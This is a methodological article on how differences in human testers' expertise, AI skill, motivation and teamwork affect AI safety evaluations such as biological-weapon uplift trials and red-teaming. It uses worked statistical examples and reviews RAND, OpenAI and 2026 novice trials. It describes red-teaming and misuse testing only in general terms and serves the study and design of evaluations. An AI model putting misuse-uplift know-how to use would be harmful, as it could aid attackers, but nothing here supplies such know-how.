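# Human testers in AI safety evaluations: how differences in their skill and judgement affect results, and how evaluators try to control for them

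## What human testers do in AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model, or a product that runs on one, can do something dangerous or behaves in ways its developers do not want. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires them for the most advanced models, and New York and California have passed laws requiring public reports on safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

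In much AI safety testing, a program puts a fixed set of questions to the model and scores the answers against a key. Other tests need people, such as volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help, specialists who try to make it misbehave, or experts who grade the outcome. A "tester" here is anyone whose performance or judgement affects the result. Because testers differ from one another, results such as whether a model helps a novice depend partly on the tester as well as on the AI.

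Researchers have studied the models far more than the testers. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that studies with human subjects are valuable, and named time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles. Bo and colleagues add that published studies of this kind are rare, and that work on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) involves people but treats them as parts of the evaluation pipeline.

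### The model alone, and people with the model

Friedland's *AI Safety Evaluations* (2025), an explainer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts evaluations into two categories. A model safety evaluation examines only the model's outputs, to see whether it can perform a certain task and how accurate its answers are. A contextual safety evaluation examines how using the model affects people's behaviour and decisions, or other systems. In Friedland's shorthand, the first tests whether the model is capable and the second whether it is useful. A model can answer a chemistry question correctly but add nothing if the answer is easy to find online.

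Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots), all from 2024, on ten medical scenarios, both alone and with human users. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the same scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, randomly assigning each to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than participants without one.

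Part of the sixty-percentage-point gap arose because participants gave the models too little information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete. Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers, which widened the gap. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing the patient, the simulated patients scored higher than the human participants, and their results did not vary in the way that people's did. The gap may well be smaller with newer chatbots, but testing the models in this study without people would not have revealed it.

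As Friedland stresses, both categories measure stand-ins for the real danger, since nobody carries out an attack to find out whether a model helps with one. In a contextual evaluation, the testers are also stand-ins for the people whose behaviour is the concern.

### Four roles

Participants attempt tasks in human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance. Most of these studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which evaluators randomly assign participants either to use the system or to join a control group that does the task without it, often with ordinary internet access. The uplift is the difference, or sometimes the ratio, between the two groups' performance. It can be zero or negative. In the medical trial, participants with access to the system did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Their task was harmless. They read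 a description of someone's symptoms and decided what that person should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

A red-teamer tries to make the system do what it should not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a mild version of this in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), where red-teamers had to extract spoilers from an application that talks about television, for example by asking how a season ends. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that some companies automate red-teaming but that human experts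 often do it. Red-teaming usually has no control group. It produces a list of the failures testers managed to provoke, so a short list can mean either that the system is robust or that the team was unimaginative.

Judges evaluate outputs or performances. For ARIA, NIST planned to have trained assessors review the conversations that red-teamers and ordinary users had with each application and decide, for example, whether a reply gave away the plot. Judges can also write the answer key before anyone is tested. In the medical trial, three doctors agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. A mistake in those lists would have affected every group's scores. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers, and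 found that panels generally had five members or fewer. The main limitations that the studies reported included the evaluators' subjectivity.

Human testers also provide baselines, which are measured levels of human performance that evaluators compare an AI system against. For example, evaluators might give a group of adults a general-knowledge quiz and use their average as the score for the model to beat. Evaluators sometimes use an existing standard instead of recruiting people to take the test. Bean and colleagues compared their models' scores on medical exam questions with the approximate pass mark of 60%. A measured baseline depends on who took the test, so the same model can score above a baseline set by students and below one set by specialists. Paskov and colleagues distinguish baselines, which are reference points for comparing results across studies or over time, from control groups,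 which are used to isolate the AI's effect within one study.

One person can fill more than one role. In the ARIA pilot, which covered seven applications from five organisations, testers used the applications and also judged them in questionnaires. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, drew on these questionnaires as well as the annotated conversations.

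### How testers differ

Friedland's examples include subject expertise, general experience, how well testers worked together, and their mood on the day. The table gives a fuller list and separates the factors evaluators can find out or fix in advance from those that emerge only after work begins.

| Variable | What differs | Known or fixed beforehand | Apparent only during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
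| Subject expertise | Knowledge of the field and practice in it | Qualifications, years of experience, score on a trial task | Whether the knowledge fits this particular task |
| Skill in using AI | Asking, checking and revising | Past use, result of a short practical test | How fast the skill grows over the study |
| Training received | Length and content of the preparation | The course and who attended it | How much each person took in |
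| Motivation and incentives | Pay, interest, stakes | Pay; answers to a questionnaire | Effort, and changes in it once people know their group |
| Teamwork | How well members share the work | Team size, earlier collaboration | Cooperation on the day |
| Instructions | Wording, level of detail, rules | The text, and a pilot check that people understand it | How each tester reads it |
| Judgement | What a person accepts as correct, harmful or credible | Agreement with other judges on practice items | Drift, fatigue, reactions to hard cases |

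*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) breaks skill in using AI down into writing precise requests, checking the output, and refining the exchange step by step. This skill is separate from subject expertise; a professor of virology, for example, may never have used a chatbot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises evaluators to measure participants' subject competence, skill in using AI, and motivation before randomly assigning them to groups, because measuring these later introduces bias. For example, participants who have just struggled with a chatbot will probably rate their own AI skill lower than they would have beforehand. The guidelines list subject expertise and skill in using AI as the strongest expected influences on how much AI helps, but this is not yet an established finding. Nobody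 has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

Testers' motivation is hard to assess in advance, even when evaluators ask about it. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied how AI affects software developers' productivity (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The data therefore lacked the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR treats its estimate of the effect as a probable lower bound. A questionnaire at sign-up could hardly have caught this. The difficulty is greater in studies of misuse, because evaluators cannot recruit real attackers. They recruit students and professionals instead, and Paskov and colleagues report that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's.

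Judgement matters for participants as well as for judges. In the medical trial, 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants put in their final answers. Participants' sifting therefore improved only slightly on the chatbots' suggestions.

### What it means to standardise a tester

Friedland concludes from examples like these that contextual evaluations, including red-teaming, contain human variables that are "difficult or impossible to standardize". According to the explainer, these variables make it hard to establish cause and effect and to compare the results of different studies.

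The harms correspond roughly to two standard concepts, internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether the AI system caused the difference that a study measured. If the people with medical knowledge had ended up in the control group of the medical trial, that group would have done better for a reason unrelated to chatbots. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. The trial might be internally valid and still provide little evidence about how nurses would do, or how the public would do with the chatbots of 2026.

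Friedland cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* repeats the claim but cites CSET for it, so it adds no independent support. Interviews by Paskov and colleagues provide some independent support. Their interviewees described uneven skill in using AI as a threat to both internal and external validity, though there were 16 of them, nearly all based in the United States.

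Randomly assigning testers to work with or without the AI keeps differences in their skill and judgement from being systematically related to who has access to it. In a large trial, that is enough to estimate the AI's average effect. Random assignment is less reliable in a trial of twenty people, where chance alone can put most of the experts in one group, and a red-teaming exercise without a control group lacks this safeguard. Even perfect randomisation does not make results comparable across studies, because it only balances the groups within each study, and different studies may recruit different kinds of testers.

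People use "standardise" to mean three different things, and how far anyone can remedy this depends on which one they mean. Suppose two organisations each hire ten people to coax spoilers out of the same chatbot about a television series. One hires fans of the series, who know what to ask for and can recognise a spoiler. The other hires people who have never watched an episode.

The organisations could make their testers alike by hiring only fans and giving them all the same hour of practice. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had proposed or used similar measures, screening recruits for skill in using AI or giving them introductory training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes uplift studies that train every participant in AI tools at the start. Friedland's "impossible" fits this meaning best, since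 no selection procedure equalises mood or imagination. Hiring only fans also limits the findings to fans. Bean and colleagues instead recruited groups that mirrored the UK's adult population, because they wanted to know how a varied public would cope.

Alternatively, the organisations could leave their testers as they are and record who has seen the series, who has used chatbots before, and what everyone was told and paid. This would not change any scores, but it would let readers see that one team found more spoilers partly because it knew where to look. The organisations could feasibly record nearly everything in the third column of the table.

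An analyst with a record of the difference can try to adjust for it afterwards by comparing fans with fans and newcomers with newcomers, or by doing the equivalent in a statistical model. This works only if both teams include fans or both include newcomers. Here, one team consists entirely of fans and the other entirely of newcomers, so the analyst cannot separate the effect of knowing the plot from the effect of any other difference between the two exercises.

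## How differences between testers change a measured effect

A tester who completes a task with an AI model's help might have completed it without that help. To measure what the AI contributed, an evaluator would need the same person's result on the same task both with the AI, written Y(1), and without it, written Y(0). Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes, and the AI's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). An evaluator can observe only one of the two outcomes, because after a first attempt the person has already seen the task.

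*Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023), a primer for mental health researchers, treats estimating an effect as a missing data problem. Each person has a possible result with the AI, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), but one of the two is always missing. In a randomised trial, chance decides which one. The control group's results therefore show roughly what the AI group would have scored without the AI, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across all the participants.

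That average can be positive even when an AI model makes most testers do worse. If the model raises three testers' scores by 40 points and lowers seven testers' scores by 5, the average gain is 8.5 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes an exercise on constructing such a case. The trial could not identify the three who gained, because it measures each tester's score either with the model or without it, but not both. This matters for safety because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than on average effects.

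### What random assignment leaves to chance

In an invented example, novices complete a task 10% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it, while experts complete it 60% of the time without AI and 65% with it. An evaluator recruits four novices and four experts, so the AI's true average effect on the eight of them is 12.5 percentage points (the mean of 20 and 5). She randomly chooses four of them to use the AI. There are 70 possible selections, and the expected success rates depend on how many of the four are experts.

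| Experts in the AI group | Number of draws | Success with AI | Success without AI | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65% | 10% | +55 points |
| 3 | 16 | 56.25% | 22.5% | +33.75 points |
| 2 | 36 | 47.5% | 35% | +12.5 points |
| 1 | 16 | 38.75% | 47.5% | −8.75 points |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 60% | −30 points |

Across all 70 draws, the measured differences average exactly 12.5 points. Random assignment guarantees that this average matches the true effect, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But the evaluator draws only once. In 34 of the 70 draws, one group gets at least three of the four experts, and in 17 the AI appears to do harm even though it helps novices and experts alike. With so few people in each group, chance variation in how each person performs on the day would spread the results further.

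Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, split a measured difference into the average effect on the people who received the treatment and the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had received it. In the draw that puts three experts in the AI group, the AI adds 5 points for each expert and 20 for the novice, which averages 8.75. Without any AI, that group would still have outscored the control group by 25 points (47.5% against 22.5%). The two parts add up to the 33.75 points in the table, most of which is not due to the AI. Randomisation makes the second part zero on average over all possible draws, but Deaton and Cartwright stress that it does not limit its size in any single trial.

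Random assignment rarely divides experts very unevenly in larger trials. If 80 testers, half of them experts, are randomly split into two equal groups, the chance that one group gets at least three quarters of the experts is about one in 67,000, compared with nearly a half in a small trial.

Statisticians disagree about how much chance imbalance between groups matters. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* retells an example by Greenland, in which one coin flip decides which of two patients gets a treatment. If the treated patient does better, the treatment may have worked, or she may have been healthier from the start, and the trial can't separate these explanations even though the assignment was random. Senn (2011), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, disagrees, and lists as a myth the belief that valid inference requires balanced groups.

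The two positions are closer than they look. Deaton and Cartwright credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with seeing that randomisation lets researchers calculate an estimate's standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. A researcher who reports a sound standard error has already allowed for unlucky draws. Researchers can't calculate one from a trial of two people, and in a trial of eight it would usually be so large that the result settled very little. Senn also calls it a myth that researchers who have randomised may ignore the traits they can observe. If three of an evaluator's four experts land in the AI group, she should account for that imbalance in her analysis.

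### Noise that hides an effect

Differences in testers' expertise can obscure an effect even when the groups are balanced. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that unqualified or inattentive participants add noise and make real effects harder to detect.

Suppose that eight teams plan a project with an AI model and four teams plan it without one. Judges give each plan a score. Within each condition, team scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an assumed figure, largely because some teams have better people than others. The variance of a group's average is the variance of the scores divided by the number of teams, and the variances of the two averages add up. The standard error of the difference is therefore

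1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 0.92 points.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.8 points here. For the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.6 points. This figure is slightly too low because it relies on a normal approximation. An exact calculation for twelve teams gives about 2.9 points.

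If the AI raised scores by one point, this study would miss the effect about four times in five. In the remaining cases, the evaluators would report a gain of at least 1.8 points, nearly twice the true effect, because smaller estimates would not be statistically significant. Harrer and colleagues list treating a null result as proof of no effect among the common errors in trial reports. That error could be serious in a safety evaluation, because readers could easily mistake "no significant uplift" from twelve teams for evidence that a model is safe to release.

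Evaluators can recruit more teams, but they would need about 36 in each condition to detect a one-point difference reliably. They can also reduce the unexplained variation in scores. Harrer and colleagues recommend adjusting for traits that predict the outcome, which narrows the margin of error when the outcome is a continuous score. If expertise accounted for half of the variance in team scores and the evaluators had measured it well, successfully adjusting for it would cut the standard error to 0.65 and the detectable difference to about 1.8 points. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because twelve teams provide little data for estimating how expertise relates to scores.

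### Why twelve teams of five are not sixty people

If each of those teams has five members, the study involves 60 people, 40 with AI and 20 without, but each team hands in one plan and receives one score. Entering that score once for each member adds no information, yet it makes the standard error appear to be 0.41 points instead of 0.92. An analyst who did this would find a "significant" difference about 38% of the time when the AI had no effect, instead of the intended 5%.

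Scoring each member individually reduces the problem but does not remove it. Teammates share a leader and a plan, and if the strongest member chooses a wrong approach early on, the others probably follow, so their scores resemble one another more than strangers' scores would. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between teams rather than within them.

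For teams of m people, adding up the variances of the individual scores and the covariances between teammates shows that the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent people by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five people per team and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 60 participants provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as 12, the number of teams. They count as 60 only if ρ is zero, meaning that working together has made teammates' results no more alike than strangers' results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report intraclass correlations when participants are in groups, so that others can make this correction.

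Teamwork also undermines the definition of the effect. Writing a person's results as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that those results depend only on whether that person has the AI. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) considers this assumption reasonable in many cases, but it fails if one team member has a chatbot and a teammate without one overhears the answers. The teammate's result then partly reflects the AI. Statisticians call this interference. Paskov and colleagues heard similar concerns about classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where participants exchange information. Evaluators can avoid interference within teams by assigning whole teams to one condition, as long as the teams keep apart. They then have to treat the team as the unit of analysis.

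### When experts and novices end up in different groups

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses "confounder" to mean a variable that causes both the exposure and the outcome. In its example, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease because wealthier people can afford both books and regular dental care.

Expertise can work in the same way if testers choose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose that, on the invented task, the experts are more curious about AI and make up 80% of those who use it but only 20% of those who don't. The users then succeed 58% of the time and the non-users 20%, a difference of 38 points, which is almost twice the AI's effect even for novices. If novices are more likely to use AI instead, and the proportions are reversed, the users succeed 37% of the time and the non-users 50%. The AI then seems to lower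 performance by 13 points, although it raises the success rate of both groups.

Recruiting more testers would not correct these two wrong answers. A larger study has less noise but the same bias, and its smaller standard errors would make the wrong answers look more convincing. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the selection bias from voluntary AI use severe, and treats random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available.

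The analysis of a properly randomised trial can reintroduce confounding. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of novices working in a physical laboratory, participants' use of language models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The experimenters randomised only access to the models, and participants decided how much to use them. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore not reliably show the effect of using AI more, because the heavy users may have been the most capable participants, or they may have been stuck.

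The standard protection is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to the control group, whatever they went on to do. Bashir and colleagues explain that this keeps the randomised comparison intact but measures the effect of being offered the AI rather than the effect of using it. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care about the effect of access, but somebody worried about a determined attacker would want to know about heavy use, which the randomised comparison doesn't measure directly.

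### When experts and novices gain by different amounts

Expertise is an effect modifier if the size of the AI's effect depends on it, as in the invented task. Suppose two institutes evaluate the same model on that task, and both randomly assign enough testers that chance has little effect on the results. Novices make up 80% of the first institute's testers and 20% of the second's. At the first institute, the control group succeeds 20% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%) and the AI group 37% of the time (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 65%).

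| Testers | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.00 |
| Experts only | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.08 |
| First institute (80% novices) | 20% | 37% | 17 points | 1.85 |
| Second institute (20% novices) | 50% | 58% | 8 points | 1.16 |

The first institute reports that the model raised success by 17 points, and the second reports 8. Both studies are sound, and both tested the same version of the model. Each institute correctly measured the average effect on the people it recruited, and on this task that average is 5 points plus 15 times the proportion of novices. An evaluator could get any figure from 5 to 20 points, without cheating, by changing the proportion of novices recruited.

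Whether expertise appears to change the effect can also depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* allows either as the definition of a causal effect. Suppose experts had gone from 60% to 80%. They would have gained 20 points, the same as the novices, who went from 10% to 30%, but the ratio would be only 1.33 for experts, compared with 3 for novices. People who already succeed 60% of the time cannot triple their success rate, however good the AI is. A claim that a model "helps novices more" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure it uses.

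In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without language models and over 17% with them, after statistical adjustment. Accuracy rose by roughly 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times its original level. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds (correct answers per wrong answer) rather than of accuracies. All these figures describe the same gain among novices. Experts who started from a higher score could gain more or less on any of these scales, and a trial without experts cannot show which.

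A study that includes both kinds of tester can report each group's gain separately, but it needs a much larger sample to show that the gains differ than to show that the AI has some effect overall.

### What randomisation cures

Random assignment solves one of these three problems, confounding, whether it comes from expertise or from a trait that nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance, but the standard error accounts for this.

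Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if they stay as they were assigned. Deaton and Cartwright point out that people who know which group they are in may behave differently because of it, and testers will almost always know whether they have a chatbot. Some may drop out. Suppose that a large trial of the invented task begins with equal numbers of novices and experts in each group, and that half of the control group's novices quit in frustration. The control group's success rate then rises from 35% to 43%, because the people who left were the most likely to fail. The AI group's rate is still 47.5%. An analyst who counts only the people who finished would report an uplift of about 4 percentage points instead of 12.5.

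The scores of the eight AI-assisted teams and four control teams would have varied just as widely if the evaluators had not assigned the teams at random. But random assignment gives the evaluators a sound basis for calculating how uncertain their estimate is, so they can at least tell that they could not have reliably detected a one-point effect.

Randomly assigning recruits to groups does not remove effect modification. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that a trial's participants would be representative of a wider population only if they were chosen at random, which it describes as virtually impossible in clinical trials because they take patients as they arrive. The two institutes would still report 17 and 8 points however carefully they randomised. If each had recorded its testers' expertise and published separate results for novices and experts, an analyst could reweight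 both studies to a common mix, provided, as *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* requires, that the analyst had also measured and adjusted for every other effect modifier on which the two sets of testers differed.

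## Subject expertise: what trials with novices and experts found

In January 2024, RAND released one of the first published uplift studies on biological weapons, which compared eight teams that had an AI model with four that did not. Friedland cites this study for the claim that expertise mattered more than access to a language model. RAND's researchers did see large differences between teams, but the highest-scoring team had no background in biology.

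### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked twelve teams of three researchers to play a malicious group and write a plan for a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, each specifying the group's aims, target and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had different language models from the summer of 2023, called LLM A and LLM B in the paper. They assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the plan. Mouton and colleagues suggested the same mix for every team: a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology, and someone used to working with language models.

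Eight specialists judged the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and scored again. The researchers multiplied each plan's two average scores and took the square root, which gave a "viability" score that penalises lopsided plans. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

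Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30 for viability, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published team scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. But an observed difference had to be roughly one point to be statistically significant, so the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. For an 80% chance, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points.

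With so few teams, one team's attitude could noticeably change the result. The control team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored 2.99, the lowest of the four control teams. If it had matched the average of the other three, the control group's average would have risen by 0.18 points and the gap between the groups would have nearly doubled, for a reason unrelated to AI.

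The researchers offer several explanations for the lack of a difference. Planning such an attack may have been too hard for the models of the time to help noticeably. The participants may also have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the study's restrictions may have kept every team from producing a workable plan. The researchers say either of these last two problems could have led to a null result even if the models were dangerous. LLM A also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns two models from 2023, at least one of which often refused to help.

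### The three added teams

RAND's claim about expertise rests mostly on three additional teams that worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black" team was highly experienced with language models but had no biological or operational background. The researchers added the black team after seeing the others struggle to get useful help from the models. The table shows all six teams for this scenario.

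| Team | Background | Access | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Standard mix | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Red | Standard mix | Internet and LLM A | 2.37 |
| Red | Standard mix | Internet and LLM B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Operations | Internet and LLM A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Operations | Internet and LLM B | 1.25 |
| Black | Language models | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |

The crimson teams scored low and the black team scored high. Mouton and colleagues conclude from this that scores appeared to vary more with a team's composition than with its access to a language model.

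Chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences between the three teams with LLM B. They had the same model and the same scenario, yet their scores spanned four points. Within each condition, the scores of the twelve original teams had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If three teams came from a population with that spread, the best and worst would typically be about 1.5 points apart.

It is much less clear that team composition caused the difference in scores. No two teams had the same background, scenario and access, so there is no way to tell how far apart two matching teams would have scored. The crimson team with LLM A scored only a quarter of a point below the red team with LLM A, so the large gap in scores attributed to inexperience comes from the other crimson team alone.

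The black team's score is also not quite comparable with the others. The team started and finished late, so only four judges scored its plan, without the two-day meeting. That meeting lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same drop would have put the black team at about 4.7, behind a red team that scored 5.11 in the second scenario.

Another problem with the comparison to AI access is that none of the added teams had an internet-only counterpart, so the study never measured how a language model affected teams like these. The researchers acknowledge that the crimson teams might have done even worse without one. Even with such counterparts, the gap between individual teams would be a poor measure of the size of the AI's effect. If LLM B had raised the score of every team that used it by two points, a large effect on this scale, the best and worst of its three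 teams would still have been four points apart. To compare the two influences fairly, the researchers would have needed several teams of each kind, some with a model and some without.

Friedland's claim is also narrower than RAND's. Mouton and colleagues wrote about team composition, which includes expertise, focus, approach and effort. The black team lacked expertise in biology but still tied for the second-highest biological score of all fifteen teams. After reading its chat logs and talking to its members, the researchers concluded that its skill with language models had not helped much either. They attributed the biological score to diligent reading of published papers. Because the best team succeeded mainly by reading carefully, the study is weak evidence that subject expertise decides the outcome.

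Two months after RAND published its report, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the report and another recent experiment were so limited that readers should use them to design future research rather than treat them as definitive. That seems right for the claim about team composition too. RAND's added teams gave later evaluators a good reason to measure expertise, but there were too few of them to show how much it matters.

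### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone worked alone on the same five written research tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

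The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than the experts without it, while the difference for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that GPT-4 helped experts more than students, whereas novices gained most in the previous section's invented task. But the two groups used different versions of the model. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered biologically risky questions without refusing. The experts may therefore have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model did not refuse risky questions. Randomisation within each group can't separate these explanations, because nobody randomised which version a participant received.

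The scoring could also have widened the gap. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, since a real attempt would have failed there. If GPT-4 gave an expert and a student the same correct advanced step, the expert was more likely to get credit for it, because experts were less likely to get the basics wrong. Experts' scores could therefore have risen more than students' even if the model was equally useful to both.

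OpenAI does not claim to have found a difference between the groups. It reports that the students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25, and declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. The students' background also weakens another of its observations, that students with GPT-4 matched experts without it on two of the five tasks, because students with a good deal of laboratory experience were already closer to the experts' level.

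A better design would have given both versions of the model to both groups, with an internet-only control group for each level of expertise. An analyst could then have seen how much of the experts' advantage remained when everyone used a model that did not refuse. This design would also have needed more participants. OpenAI notes that even its two-group design, with 100 participants, could detect only very large effects.

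Neither RAND nor OpenAI found that access to a model made a statistically significant difference, but they interpreted their results differently. Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models they tested. OpenAI concluded that its research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to dangerous information. OpenAI suggests that the studies may disagree because it used a different model, a larger sample, different tasks and scoring, shorter sessions, and individuals rather than teams. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the disagreement was due to the testers.

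### Two trials of "novices"

Two papers from February 2026 concentrate on people with little experience in biology, and at first sight they contradict each other.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people worked in a physical laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus, using materials chosen so that the work could not produce a dangerous one. They had equipment and objectives but no protocols, and the only laboratory training they received was in safety. The researchers gave every participant four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

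The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did so. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the control group to succeed. They calculate that with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the tasks.

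The individual tasks were more informative. In the task of growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI probably helped a little but may not have helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

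The second paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, has a much larger headline figure of 4.16. Its participants answered biology questions and completed coding tasks on a computer. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on a test of practical virology, and 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it on a test about handling human pathogens. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that the experts had taken without AI.

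The laboratory trial's pooled figure of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, whereas the computer-based figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so the two cannot be compared directly. Their intervals do not overlap, as the first ends at 2.62 and the second begins at 2.63, but the difference in scale means this does not show that the results contradict each other. In the cell task, for example, AI multiplied the success rate by 1.25 but the odds of success by 1.8. On a common scale, the computer-based gains are still larger, but the gap is smaller than 1.4 against 4.16 suggests.

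The rest of the gap could have many causes, because the studies shared little apart from the word "novice" and the models they used.

| | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted as a novice | Anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three laboratory techniques | People who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
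| Who took part | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields | 10 people, mainly from the humanities and social sciences, for the questions; 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience for the coding tasks |
| Assignment | Random, one condition per person | The 10 alternated between conditions; each of the 47 worked in one condition |
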